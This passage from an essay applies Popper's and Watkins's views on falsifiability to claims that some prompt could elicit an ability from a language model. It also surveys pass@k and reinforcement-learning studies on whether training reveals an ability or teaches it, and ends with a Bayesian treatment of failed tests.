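In *Falsifiability*, the book's fourth chapter, Popper held that refuting a universal claim takes an effect that others can reproduce, not just a single contrary report. J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), adds that the bare assertion that a counterexample exists somewhere never counts as a refutation in science. Scientists want to know where it is and, ideally, how to produce it again. A saved prompt, together with the model version and sampling settings, is therefore a much better refutation of an inability claim than a report that someone got the model to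 do the task once, because anyone with access to the model can run the prompt again.

### A spell to summon the Devil

Popper's best-known example of an untestable existential claim is also about finding the right words. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he considers the theory that some finite series of Latin elegiac couplets, if recited in the right manner at a certain time and place, is immediately followed by the appearance of the Devil. Everything in the theory is observable, including the Devil, whom Popper describes as a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof. A successful recital would prove the theory, but no list of failed recitals could refute it, because there are always other verses, other ways of pronouncing them, and other times and places to try.

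Popper was arguing against philosophers who counted a statement as empirical if observation could verify it. On that view the theory about the Devil is empirical, and some of his friends accepted this but said the theory was false. Popper asked what grounds they had for calling it false, since no observation could show that it was. He added that, on the theory of probability his opponents favoured, a claim that something exists is almost certain to be true in an infinite or sufficiently large universe, and no evidence could ever lower its probability. Anyone who treats the theory about the Devil as empirical then has every reason to believe it and no reason to reject it. Popper preferred to call it metaphysical, which left him free to reject it on other grounds.

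The part of this argument about probability is weaker than the rest. The claim that evidence can never lower the probability of the existential claim holds only if the opposing universal claim starts with a probability of zero, as Popper believed all universal theories do. If someone gives "no such spell exists" even a small positive probability, failed recitals can raise it, provided that a recital had some chance of working if the spell does exist. Failures can therefore count against the existential claim without contradicting it, though how much they should count is a separate question.

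A similar example in the same book clarifies what Popper meant by other grounds. He says the claim that there is a Latin formula that cures all diseases is also irrefutable, but that everything people know about diseases counts against it. That knowledge came largely from observation, so observations bear on whether the formula exists, but only through theories about disease. Claims about prompts can be rejected in the same way. For example, someone might claim that a single prompt would get a language model to name the winning numbers of every future lottery. We can reject this without trying any prompts, because neither the model's weights nor the prompt contains information about the draws.

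The search for a prompt is logically similar to the search for the spell. In both cases someone is looking for a string of words that has a certain effect, and the sampling settings and harness correspond to the manner of recital. But the evidence is very different. People have repeatedly found prompts that turned a model's failures into successes, whereas nobody has ever found a spell that summons anything. That record is a reason to take a new claim about a prompt seriously. Being impossible to refute is not a reason, because the claim about the spell can't be refuted either.

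If any prompt is allowed, the claim that some prompt would work is often trivially true, because some prompts contain the answer. Anyone who means more than this has to restrict which prompts count.

### When every failure is supposed to have a cure

Defenders of a model sometimes make a stronger claim, that whatever the model fails at, some prompt would put it right. This has the form "for every failure there is a prompt that cures it", or, with t for a task that the model has failed,

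∀t ∃p W(t, p).

Watkins called statements of this form all-and-some statements. His main example, taken from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is "every substance has a solvent". Finding a solvent for gold would not prove this, because other substances remain, and failing to find one would not refute it, because one may still be found. An all-and-some claim can therefore be neither proved nor refuted, whereas a single success proves a plain existential claim.

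Although the claim that every failure has some prompt that would fix it cannot be refuted, it is easy to find examples that agree with it, which can make it look well supported. Watkins compared all-and-some claims like this one to the claim that a house is haunted. Someone who watches all night and sees nothing has not refuted the claim, since ghosts are often invisible, but someone who hears rustling takes it as confirmation. Similarly, each time someone finds a prompt that fixes a failure, as Cammarata did with GPT-3, a believer can count it as another confirmation and leave the unfixed failures for later.

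Watkins didn't think a list of confirming cases was worth much. To test the claim that all swans are white, he wrote, we should ask a swan-keeper whether he has ever seen one that wasn't, not how many white ones he has seen. For the claim about prompts, the corresponding question is whether anyone has ever met a failure that no prompt could fix. Nobody could establish that just by trying prompts. A list of failures that prompts have fixed is therefore good evidence that many failures can be fixed this way, but poor evidence that all of them can.

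Hempel had suggested to Watkins a way in which evidence might count against such a claim. To cast doubt on the claim that every substance has a solvent, one could try a single substance in many liquids and record that it dissolved in none of them. Watkins replied that even one entry in such a record is uncertain, because a lump of sugar failing to dissolve in one glass of water doesn't show that sugar is insoluble in water. Similarly, one wrong answer at a high temperature doesn't show that a prompt fails, because the next sample may be right. At temperature zero, one run settles whether that prompt works for that question, but it doesn't settle whether some untried prompt would work.

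Some statements of this form can be tested. Watkins contrasted "everybody has a soul-mate" with "everybody has a mother". Once the claim about mothers is spelled out in terms of who was joined to whom by an umbilical cord, it gives directions for finding any given person's mother, and an investigator who followed them might discover that someone had started life in a test tube. The claim about soul-mates gives no such directions, so failing to find someone's soul-mate does not refute it. Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, complained that Watkins never faced the question of which all-and-some statements are testable. The example of mothers makes that complaint unfair, but Hempel usefully added that such a statement can become testable when it is joined to another hypothesis.

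The claim that for every arithmetic mistake there is a prompt that corrects it becomes testable when combined with a second hypothesis: if any prompt corrects a mistake, the instruction to work step by step corrects it too. Together they imply that this instruction corrects every arithmetic mistake, so a single sum that the model still gets wrong with the instruction contradicts the pair. A defender can keep the original claim by giving up the added hypothesis, but must then either propose another hypothesis about which prompts will work or return to a claim that can't be tested.

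Watkins argued that all-and-some statements are meaningful even when they are untestable, because they conflict with other statements that can be tested. "Every substance has a solvent" conflicts with "gold is insoluble". Likewise, someone who believes that every failure can be fixed by some prompt must deny that any task is beyond the model under all prompts. In practice, the belief serves as a policy of continuing to search. Watkins allowed that such stubbornness is sometimes more fruitful in science than giving up, and the record with prompts suggests that it sometimes succeeds there too. This may be a reason to keep searching, but it is not evidence that a working prompt exists.

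### How many prompts there are

A good objection is that Popper's argument concerns claims about an unlimited domain, whereas the number of possible prompts is finite, because a language model takes a limited number of tokens at a time, all from a fixed vocabulary. The claim is also about one named model, but strictly existential statements don't refer to any particular thing.

Popper himself drew the distinction behind this objection. He contrasted a law about the energy of all oscillators, anywhere and at any time, with the statement that no human being now living is taller than eight feet. The second covers a finite group, so in principle one could replace it with a long list of statements about particular people and check them all. He called it numerically universal and did not count it as a law. "No prompt of up to 1,000 tokens gets this model to do the task" is also numerically universal.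 In principle, someone could try every such prompt, and if they all failed, the claim that one of them works would be false.

This is possible for very short prompts. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the task is a single question, and a tester can try 1,000 prompts a second at temperature zero.

| Tokens placed before the question | Number of prompts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
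| 1 | 10⁵ | under two minutes |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | about four months |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | over 30,000 years |
| 1,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | see below |

The last figure is 100,000 to the power of 1,000. A tester testing a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10³⁵ of them, less than one in 10⁴⁹⁶⁴.

The objection is logically correct, because the claim is not strictly existential and a possible set of results would contradict it. But that set consists of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ failures, and nobody will ever be able to report them all. According to Watkins, Popper required the reports that test a theory to be ones that different people can check in practice. By that requirement, the claim about 1,000-token prompts is no more refutable than the one about the spell.

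Watkins gives an example of a partial search. If there is a mermaid in a region, an explorer who can search all of it should expect to find her. If the explorer can search only a random tenth of it, the chance falls to one in ten, and it approaches zero as the region grows without limit while the searched area stays the same. A prompt search has better odds than this suggests, because testers don't choose prompts at random, and if one wording works, many similar wordings probably do too. But these are further beliefs about where working prompts are and how common they are. The expectation that a search will succeed comes almost entirely from those beliefs rather than from the bare claim that a working prompt exists.

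A claim about all prompts, even if there are infinitely many, can sometimes be settled without trying them. If the software around a model cuts off every reply after ten tokens, no prompt will get that system to write a sonnet in one reply. Anyone with a theory of how the system works can be sure of this, just as an engineer can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without building it. Few of the abilities that people argue about are as easy to rule out.

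### Existence claims that belong to a theory

Theories can also make existential claims testable. Popper discussed hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The periodic system implied that such an element existed, which looks like a scientific claim of exactly the form he wanted to exclude. He replied that the claim alone had not led anyone to the element. By his account, all attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, so that chemists knew what to look for. Popper held that an existential claim rules out nothing by itself, but he accepted that it can add to what a larger theory rules out.

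A theory of prompting could predict what kind of prompt would work, as Bohr's theory predicted the properties of hafnium. Suppose the theory is that GPT-3 answered nonsense questions as if they made sense because nothing in Lacker's prompt showed that it could reject a question. The theory then predicts that a prompt which permits rejection and gives examples of both sensible and nonsense questions will work on questions the model has not yet been given. If such prompts fail, that is evidence against the theory, and the claim that some prompt would work loses the support the theory gave it.

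Critics still found it perverse to exclude bare existential claims from science. Hempel had objected in 1945 that Popper's rule severely limits the forms a scientific hypothesis may take. Part of Popper's answer was that his rule tested whether a claim was scientific, not whether it was meaningful, so an excluded claim could still be meaningful and even true. He also admitted that he could easily have changed the rule to admit claims that observation can verify. He refused because the theory about the Devil would then count as empirical, and his critics would have no observation to cite against it. Watkins added that Popper had looked for a purely existential scientific theory and had found only existential claims that were parts of testable universal theories. Watkins remarked that Hempel had merely asserted that purely existential ones exist.

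Whether to call a bare existential claim "scientific" is largely a matter of convention, and little about language models depends on it. Watkins's treatment of verified cases also makes excluding such claims from science seem less strange. Someone who says that coelacanths exist usually means that these fish are swimming in the sea today, which is a claim with a place and a date. Similarly, once a tester has found a working prompt, the interesting claim is that this prompt works on this model, and anyone can test that.

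According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that might have turned out false. The claim that some prompt would work therefore gains no support from having survived every test so far, because it would have survived whatever the tests had shown.

### Rewriting the claim so that it can fail

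Watkins describes a man looking for a cure for a disease, who meets one disappointment after another. If he gives up, he has in effect refuted the hypothesis that three years of hard research would uncover a cure. If he never gives up, the existence of a cure has become an article of faith for him. The three-year limit turns a claim about what exists into a claim about what a finite search will find.

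The claim that some prompt would get a model to recognise nonsense can be rewritten in this way. The numbers below are invented, and others would work as long as everyone agrees on them before the test. Popper likewise demanded that psychoanalysts say beforehand which observations would refute their theories.

> Three people will work for ten days, with unlimited use of a set of practice questions, and then hand in at most 20 prompts. With at least one of these prompts, the model will correctly label at least 90 of 100 new nonsense questions and at least 90 of 100 new questions that are odd but sensible.

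The sensible questions are Davis's way of catching a model that rejects anything unusual. Each of the other terms rules out an excuse that someone could otherwise make after a failure.

| Term | What the parties agree on | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 200 questions, sealed until the prompts are in; the model must reply "nonsense" or "sensible" | "Those were the wrong questions" |
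| Success rate | 90 out of 100 on each kind | "It got some right, so the ability is there" |
| Settings | Same weights, temperature zero, no tools | "It would have worked with other settings" |
| Class of prompts | English, at most 1,000 tokens, no list of answers | "A stranger prompt would have worked" |
| Elicitation budget | Three people, ten days, 20 prompts | "They gave up too soon" |

The rewritten claim is refuted if, for every prompt the team hands in, the model correctly labels 89 or fewer of the nonsense questions or 89 or fewer of the sensible ones. Testing 20 prompts on 200 questions takes 4,000 runs. The claim is also false if the team hands in no prompts, since the claim was that the team would produce one that works. A single prompt that reaches 90 on both kinds of question verifies the claim.

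Popper's fourth chapter lists the usual ways to rescue a claim that has failed, including changing a definition and casting doubt on the experimenter. He allowed some changes, but he counted a changed theory as a new one that has to face a new test, and he accepted an added hypothesis only if the theory then rules out more than before. "The team was no good at writing prompts" rules out nothing unless the defender names a better team. "The prompts needed an example of an odd but sensible question" is better, because it predicts that prompts with such an example will reach 90. Popper also said that a theorist may not save a theory by appealing to derivations that somebody will discover in the future, and the same rule should apply to prompts that somebody will discover.

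The new claim is partly about the team, so it can be false even if a working prompt exists, and refuting it does not refute the original claim. Someone who cares only about whether the prompt exists may feel, correctly, that the subject has been changed, but no number of failed attempts could answer the original question.

A smaller budget also makes the claim stronger. If ten days are enough to find a working prompt, so are a hundred, but the reverse doesn't follow. The ten-day claim therefore rules out more and is easier to refute. A failed ten-day search leaves the hundred-day claim open, while a failed hundred-day search refutes both, provided it included everything the team could have done in ten days. A defender who asks for a larger budget after each failure is making a weaker claim each time. With no limit on the budget, the claim is once again only that some prompt would work.

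## Telling an ability that was revealed from one that was taught

A budget makes it possible to refute a claim about a latent ability, but if the budget is too large, almost any model will pass. Someone who wants a model to name the capital of Mongolia can write the answer into the prompt, draw samples until "Ulaanbaatar" turns up, or fine-tune the model on the right answer. All three methods produce the correct answer without showing that the model already knew it. If they all count as elicitation, then every model has every ability, and we learn nothing about a model by calling one of its abilities latent.

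The rewritten claim about nonsense questions ruled out prompts that contain a list of answers. Such a rule is harder to write for sampling and training, because the amount of each can vary. A few samples or a little training may reveal an ability, but a great deal of either can produce a success that depends very little on what the original model could do.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

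Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly in one sample, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If software draws each sample afresh, with the same weights, prompt and settings, the samples are independent. The probability that k samples all fail is then 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with p = 0.001 almost always fails on a single attempt, but its pass@k reaches 63% at k = 1,000. For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Ordinary sampling gives every token some chance of being picked, so with unlimited samples any model, even the random UNIFORM, would count as able to solve every task whose answer fits within its output limit.

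Short answers make this a practical problem. Someone who guesses blindly among four options has a 25% chance of being right the first time and a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 guesses. Researchers often test reasoning on the AIME, an American math contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked such numbers at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each guess, so with 1,000 guesses per problem it would get about 63% of the problems right at least once.

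Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the correct sample. Picking one sample out of 1,000 takes up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, which is also what it takes to specify a number from 0 to 999. So when the random guesser gets such a number right, all the information in the answer comes from the answer key. Picking the one working program out of 1,000 also takes at most about 10 bits, but specifying any but the simplest programs takes far more, so most of the information in the program came from the model.

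### What reinforcement learning does to the curve

Pass@k became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem and software checks the final answers, giving each solution a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then computes an "advantage" for each solution:

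A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable. If two solutions out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Models trained this way score much higher in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether the training lets a model solve problems that the original (base) model could not, or only makes it succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve.

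Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They used six mathematics benchmarks, and tested mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 samples per question. They also tested programming and problems with diagrams.

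With one sample per question, the trained models did better than their base models. As the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Two trained models with especially strong AIME results started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but lost that lead as k increased.

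The curves can cross because each question has its own success probability p, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training pushes some of these probabilities towards 1 and lowers others. For example, on a benchmark with two questions, the base model might have a 5% chance of solving each, while the trained model has a 90% chance on one and 0% on the other.

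| Samples per question (k) | Base model (invented) | Trained model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind makes models find correct solutions more efficiently but gives them no fundamentally new way of reasoning. Besides the curves, they reported that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On two of the problems, they found that the base model assigned similar probabilities to the trained model's solutions and to its own more typical ones. Longer training also reduced coverage. Over 450 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on a separate test set fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

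The pattern has exceptions. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on that test set, and pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so the best finished slightly ahead of the base model. On another benchmark, MATH500, all six finished slightly ahead. Among about 50 programming problems with listed results, the trained model solved one that the base model did not. These differences are small, but they make "no better at large k" a safer summary than "always worse".

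Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by guessing. They read its solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of samples, and found sound reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of them. For AIME 2024, they removed 12 problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, they found sound reasoning for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the base model's successes, though six problems is a very small sample.

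They acknowledged that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they based their case on practical values such as 128 or 1,024. Their conclusion that the trained model's ability lies within the base model's therefore depends on that choice of k.

### Correct reasoning, longer training and thresholds

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with its trained version, counting a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. The base model caught up as before on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025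 contest is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data was collected, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva and little on two easier benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they had another language model judge the reasoning in each one several times, and they checked some of its judgments themselves. Repeating the judgments reduces random errors, but it would not reveal a consistent bias toward the trained model's style.

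Even if the judge was right every time, a lead at every tested k does not show that training created an ability. Suppose training raises the chance of a correct solution with sound reasoning from 0.0005 to 0.5. At k = 1,024, the base model has a 40% chance of producing at least one such solution, and the trained model is almost certain to produce one. The trained model leads at every k, even though the base model could already solve the problem about once in 2,000 samples. Wen and colleagues do show that counting correct answers alone can hide a real improvement in reasoning.

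Others replied that the training had been too short and too narrow. Wen and colleagues write that Mingjie Liu's team, which developed a longer training method called ProRL, suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Liu's team reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also a loss in pass@k. Yang Chen and colleagues reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on a programming benchmark, where guessing is hard. If these gains hold up, reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a realistic number of samples. More training steps alone are not enough, since they lowered pass@256 in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

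Wang and colleagues define ability differently. They count a model as unable to do a task if its success rate is below about 0.023, and as able if the rate is at least 0.125. They chose the lower threshold because a model that fails 128 times in a row very probably has a success rate below it, and the upper one because a model at that rate averages one success in eight samples. They classify tasks in between as in transition.

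On this definition, training can create an ability without adding any knowledge. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), which counts as being unable to do it. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵), which counts as being able to.

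To test this, Wang and colleagues used four made-up systems of calculation. In one, the model adds journeys forwards and backwards along a line, with the distances written in base 7 and letters in place of digits. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The trained models reached the upper threshold on 22.6% of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 samples, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The product of the success rates for the separate steps predicted performance on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had previously done well, which fits the idea that training raises some probabilities while lowering others.

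This is good evidence that practising single steps can make longer calculations reliable. Whether it shows a new ability depends on how "new ability" is defined. In the five-step example, the base model has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 samples. Both Yue and colleagues and Wang and colleagues would accept these success rates, but with k = 1,000, Yue and colleagues would probably say that the ability was already there, while Wang and colleagues would say that training created it. Wang and colleagues also list Wen and colleagues among the researchers who hold that training only brings out existing abilities, although Wen and colleagues present their results as evidence of a real advance beyond the base model.

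The harness also affects the success rate. Suppose a harness checked each step and let the untrained model try it up to ten times before moving on. The model would finish the five-step problem 87% of the time, using at most 50 single-step samples. If the model instead made 50 attempts at the whole problem, the chance that at least one would succeed is only 11%. The weights are the same in both cases, but the checker gives the model information it would not otherwise have.

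Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reinforcement learning alone may fail to extend what a model can do. The model attempts each problem several times and learns from each attempt's advantage, which is based on how far its reward is from the group's average. If every attempt is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 0.001 chance of being right, a group of eight will all be wrong more than 99% of the time, so the model gets the least feedback on the problems it finds hardest.

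Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 samples. They chose 20 near that limit, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

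The teacher's solutions covered so few problems that they can hardly have taught the model the methods for everything it later solved. Cai and colleagues had asked the teacher to try several approaches and check its own work, so the solutions may have prompted the model to use methods it had already learned. All these experiments used fairly small models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply when leading developers train much larger ones.

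### Does fine-tuning mostly select?

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023), generalizes the idea that a few examples can bring out what a model already knows. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text, and later fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou's team supported the hypothesis by turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

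As stated, the hypothesis is hard to disprove. "Almost all" doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed, and a defender can describe many improvements as changes of format, even a shift from answering immediately to working through problems. Its supporters need a way to tell whether training selected an existing ability or taught a new one that doesn't depend on how someone describes the result.

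Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from a formula for reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible new probability is

q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

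where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities the model already had. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β is 0.1, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand then reaches 96%, whereas one with a probability of one in a billion stays at about 0.002%.

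The formula does not show where selection ends, because halving β would raise the probability of the billion-to-one answer to 33%. In practice, training would not reach 33%, because the model would almost certainly never produce that answer and so never earn the reward. The formula also describes an ideal result under a penalty that Yue and colleagues left out when they compared algorithms.

Li and Liu define elicitation as making answers more probable when the model could already produce them within a practical budget, and creation as extending what it can produce. They call the range of answers the model can produce within that budget its accessible support. They note that a nonzero probability would be too weak a test for including an answer. They count rare answers that turn up under repeated sampling as part of the accessible support. Answers that depend on a long series of improbable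 steps lie near its edge, and the model may need search, tools or feedback on each step to reach them. Li and Liu accept that this range depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring and the budget, and that it has no single correct measurement.

A more direct test for selection is to bring out the behaviour without training. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means changing the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The team recorded how these numbers changed in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model when it reasoned step by step, converted the change to fit a 7-billion-parameter model, and added it while the smaller model was answering. The smaller model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without an instruction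 to reason step by step. The developer's fine-tuned version of the smaller model scored 18.2% with such an instruction.

The added change contained no solutions, so it could hardly have taught the model mathematics. This is strong evidence that some of what fine-tuning appears to add was already in the model. It is weaker evidence for the general hypothesis, because the change came from a larger model, Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned its strength on separate practice questions, and the steered model still failed four times out of five.

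Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct label. A label to which it gives probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so a yes-or-no label costs 1 bit if the model has no idea and close to 0 if it is almost certain. Their measure is

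excess description length = (total cost of the n training labels) − n × (average cost of a new label after training).

Suppose two models both start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. One improves after five examples and the other after 80.

| | Cost of the 100 training labels | Cost of 100 new labels after training | Information absorbed |
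|---|---|---|---|
| Improves after 5 examples | 14.5 bits | 10 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Improves after 80 examples | 82 bits | 10 bits | 72 bits |

The models scored the same as each other both before and after training, but the first learned much less from the examples, as one would expect if it already had the ability and only needed to identify the task. Donoway and colleagues expect teaching to differ in another way. When a task has many parts, each further example may for a time be more useful than the last, because the model can't do the task until it has seen most of the parts.

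They note that the measure describes a model together with a training method, because a different learning rate can change the result. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, because a model also absorbs information when it learns to write "The answer is" before each answer. The measure has no cut-off for deciding whether 4.5 bits or 72 should count as teaching.

### Where to draw the line

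Counting samples cannot teach the model anything, because sampling does not change the weights. But the count does not distinguish a lucky guess from rare good reasoning unless someone reads the solutions, and it makes long tasks look impossible for a model that can do every step. The count also depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, which kept the comparison fair, but those models might have needed fewer samples with examples.

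*LIMA* relied on the amount of training data as a seemingly natural measure of teaching. Counting examples is crude, though, because one example may be a single word and another a whole textbook. Donoway and colleagues point out that even one label can provide a lot of information. Suppose a model is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the correct label is "yes", that one word identifies the rule and provides 10 bits.

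Measuring the information itself is better, but a small amount does not always mean that the ability was already there. It also takes about 10 bits to tell a model a three-digit door code that it did not already know. The difference is that a model told the code can only repeat those 10 bits, while a model that has identified the right rule from one example can answer thousands of new questions.

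Transfer to untrained tasks is an important part of any test. If fine-tuning on a few questions in French also improves a model's answers in German, the model's knowledge of German did not come from the examples. But transfer alone can't show whether an ability was revealed or taught, because good teaching also transfers. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on single operations could do longer calculations they had never practised, but so could a well-taught pupil.

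Compute is easy to count but is probably the worst guide to whether an ability was taught. Drawing a billion samples from a model takes far more compute than fine-tuning it on one new phone number, but only the fine-tuning teaches it anything. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, one algorithm used three to six times as many samples per batch as the others, yet had the lowest pass@256 on the test set. If the limit were set in dollars, an ability could also change from taught to latent just because chips became cheaper.

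The most informative way to tell whether an ability was revealed or taught is to compare the information the elicitor supplied, including any selection of samples, with what the model could then do that this information did not contain. Cammarata's prompt did well by this standard, to the extent that it worked, because GPT-3 then rejected nonsense questions that were not in the prompt. The comparison fails when a short rule has many consequences. If a prompt explains an invented card game in 100 words and the model then plays it well, the prompt has both taught the model the rules and revealed that it can follow rules, so there is no useful answer to whether "the ability" was taught or revealed.

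Success rates, sample counts and the contents of the training data are matters of fact, but the threshold for saying that a model already had an ability is a convention, like the height at which a person counts as tall. Some cases are clear under any reasonable convention. A model that recites a random 20-digit number after training on it learned the number from that training, and a model that translates well as soon as the request is worded politely could already translate. The dispute about reinforcement learning is harder to settle because many of its cases fall between these two.

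The best convention depends on why someone is asking. If the worry is misuse, the budget should match the resources a misuser could have, and a little fine-tuning should count as revealing, since Donoway and colleagues warn that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability. If the question is what GPT-3's weights could do in 2020, any training that changes the weights counts as teaching. The convention has to be fixed before the test. Otherwise, a defender can accept a success after 1,000 samples while a critic rejects anything that needed more than 128.

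## When a failed test counts against the ability

Suppose both sides agree beforehand on the budget and on what counts as teaching, and the model still fails. A defender can say that the model has the ability but failed for some other reason. Perhaps the model misread the instructions, the harness lost its notes, or the grader marked right answers wrong. These things happen, so a critic can't simply dismiss the explanation. But if such explanations are always accepted, no failure will count against the ability.

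### What a failure contradicts

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist needs other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the experiment shows that something in the set is false, but not which part. One of Duhem's examples was the theory that light consists of particles, from which Newton's followers had deduced that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem held that this refuted only the combination of the particle theory and the other assumptions used in the deduction, and that a determined defender could have kept the theory by giving up one of those assumptions. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to beliefs in general, arguing that people can keep any statement if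 they are willing to change enough of the others. Philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

When someone tests a language model, the deduction looks like this:

(A and X₁ and X₂ and X₃ and X₄) → success.

The prediction that a model will pass a test rests on the claim that it has the ability (A) and on four auxiliary assumptions: that the model understood the instructions (X₁), that the budget was adequate (X₂), that the harness was sound (X₃), and that the grader was right (X₄). A failure shows that at least one of the five is false, but it doesn't follow that A is. The harness might, for instance, contain a filter that masks the ability.

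### How far a failure should lower confidence

Probabilities help where logic doesn't. Let a be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let x be the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions hold. Assume that these are independent, and that the model succeeds only if it has the ability and the auxiliaries hold, and always succeeds then. The probability of failure is 1 − ax, and Bayes' rule gives

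P(ability | failure) = a(1 − x) / (1 − ax).

| Auxiliaries hold, before the test | Ability, before | Ability, after a failure | Auxiliaries hold, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

For example, the calculation for the first row is 0.06/0.46. A failure multiplies the odds in favour of the ability by 1 − x, so it can nearly rule out the ability if the test was very likely sound, but is only weak evidence if the test was as likely as not to be faulty.

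A test that relies on several assumptions can be unreliable even if each one is probably true. If each of the four auxiliary assumptions independently has a 0.9 probability of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 0.66, and a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 0.6 to 0.34. A failure is also weaker evidence when the ability itself is unreliable. If a model with the ability succeeds only 80% of the time even when nothing is wrong with the test, a failure in the first row lowers the probability to 0.30 instead of 0.13.

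A defender who gave the auxiliaries a probability of 0.9 before the test may wrongly conclude from the failure that the test was probably no good. By the formula, the failure lowers the 0.9 only to 0.78. Putting 0.78 back into the formula would count the same failure twice. To get down to 0.5, the defender needs further evidence that the test was faulty.

### Rescues that could fail

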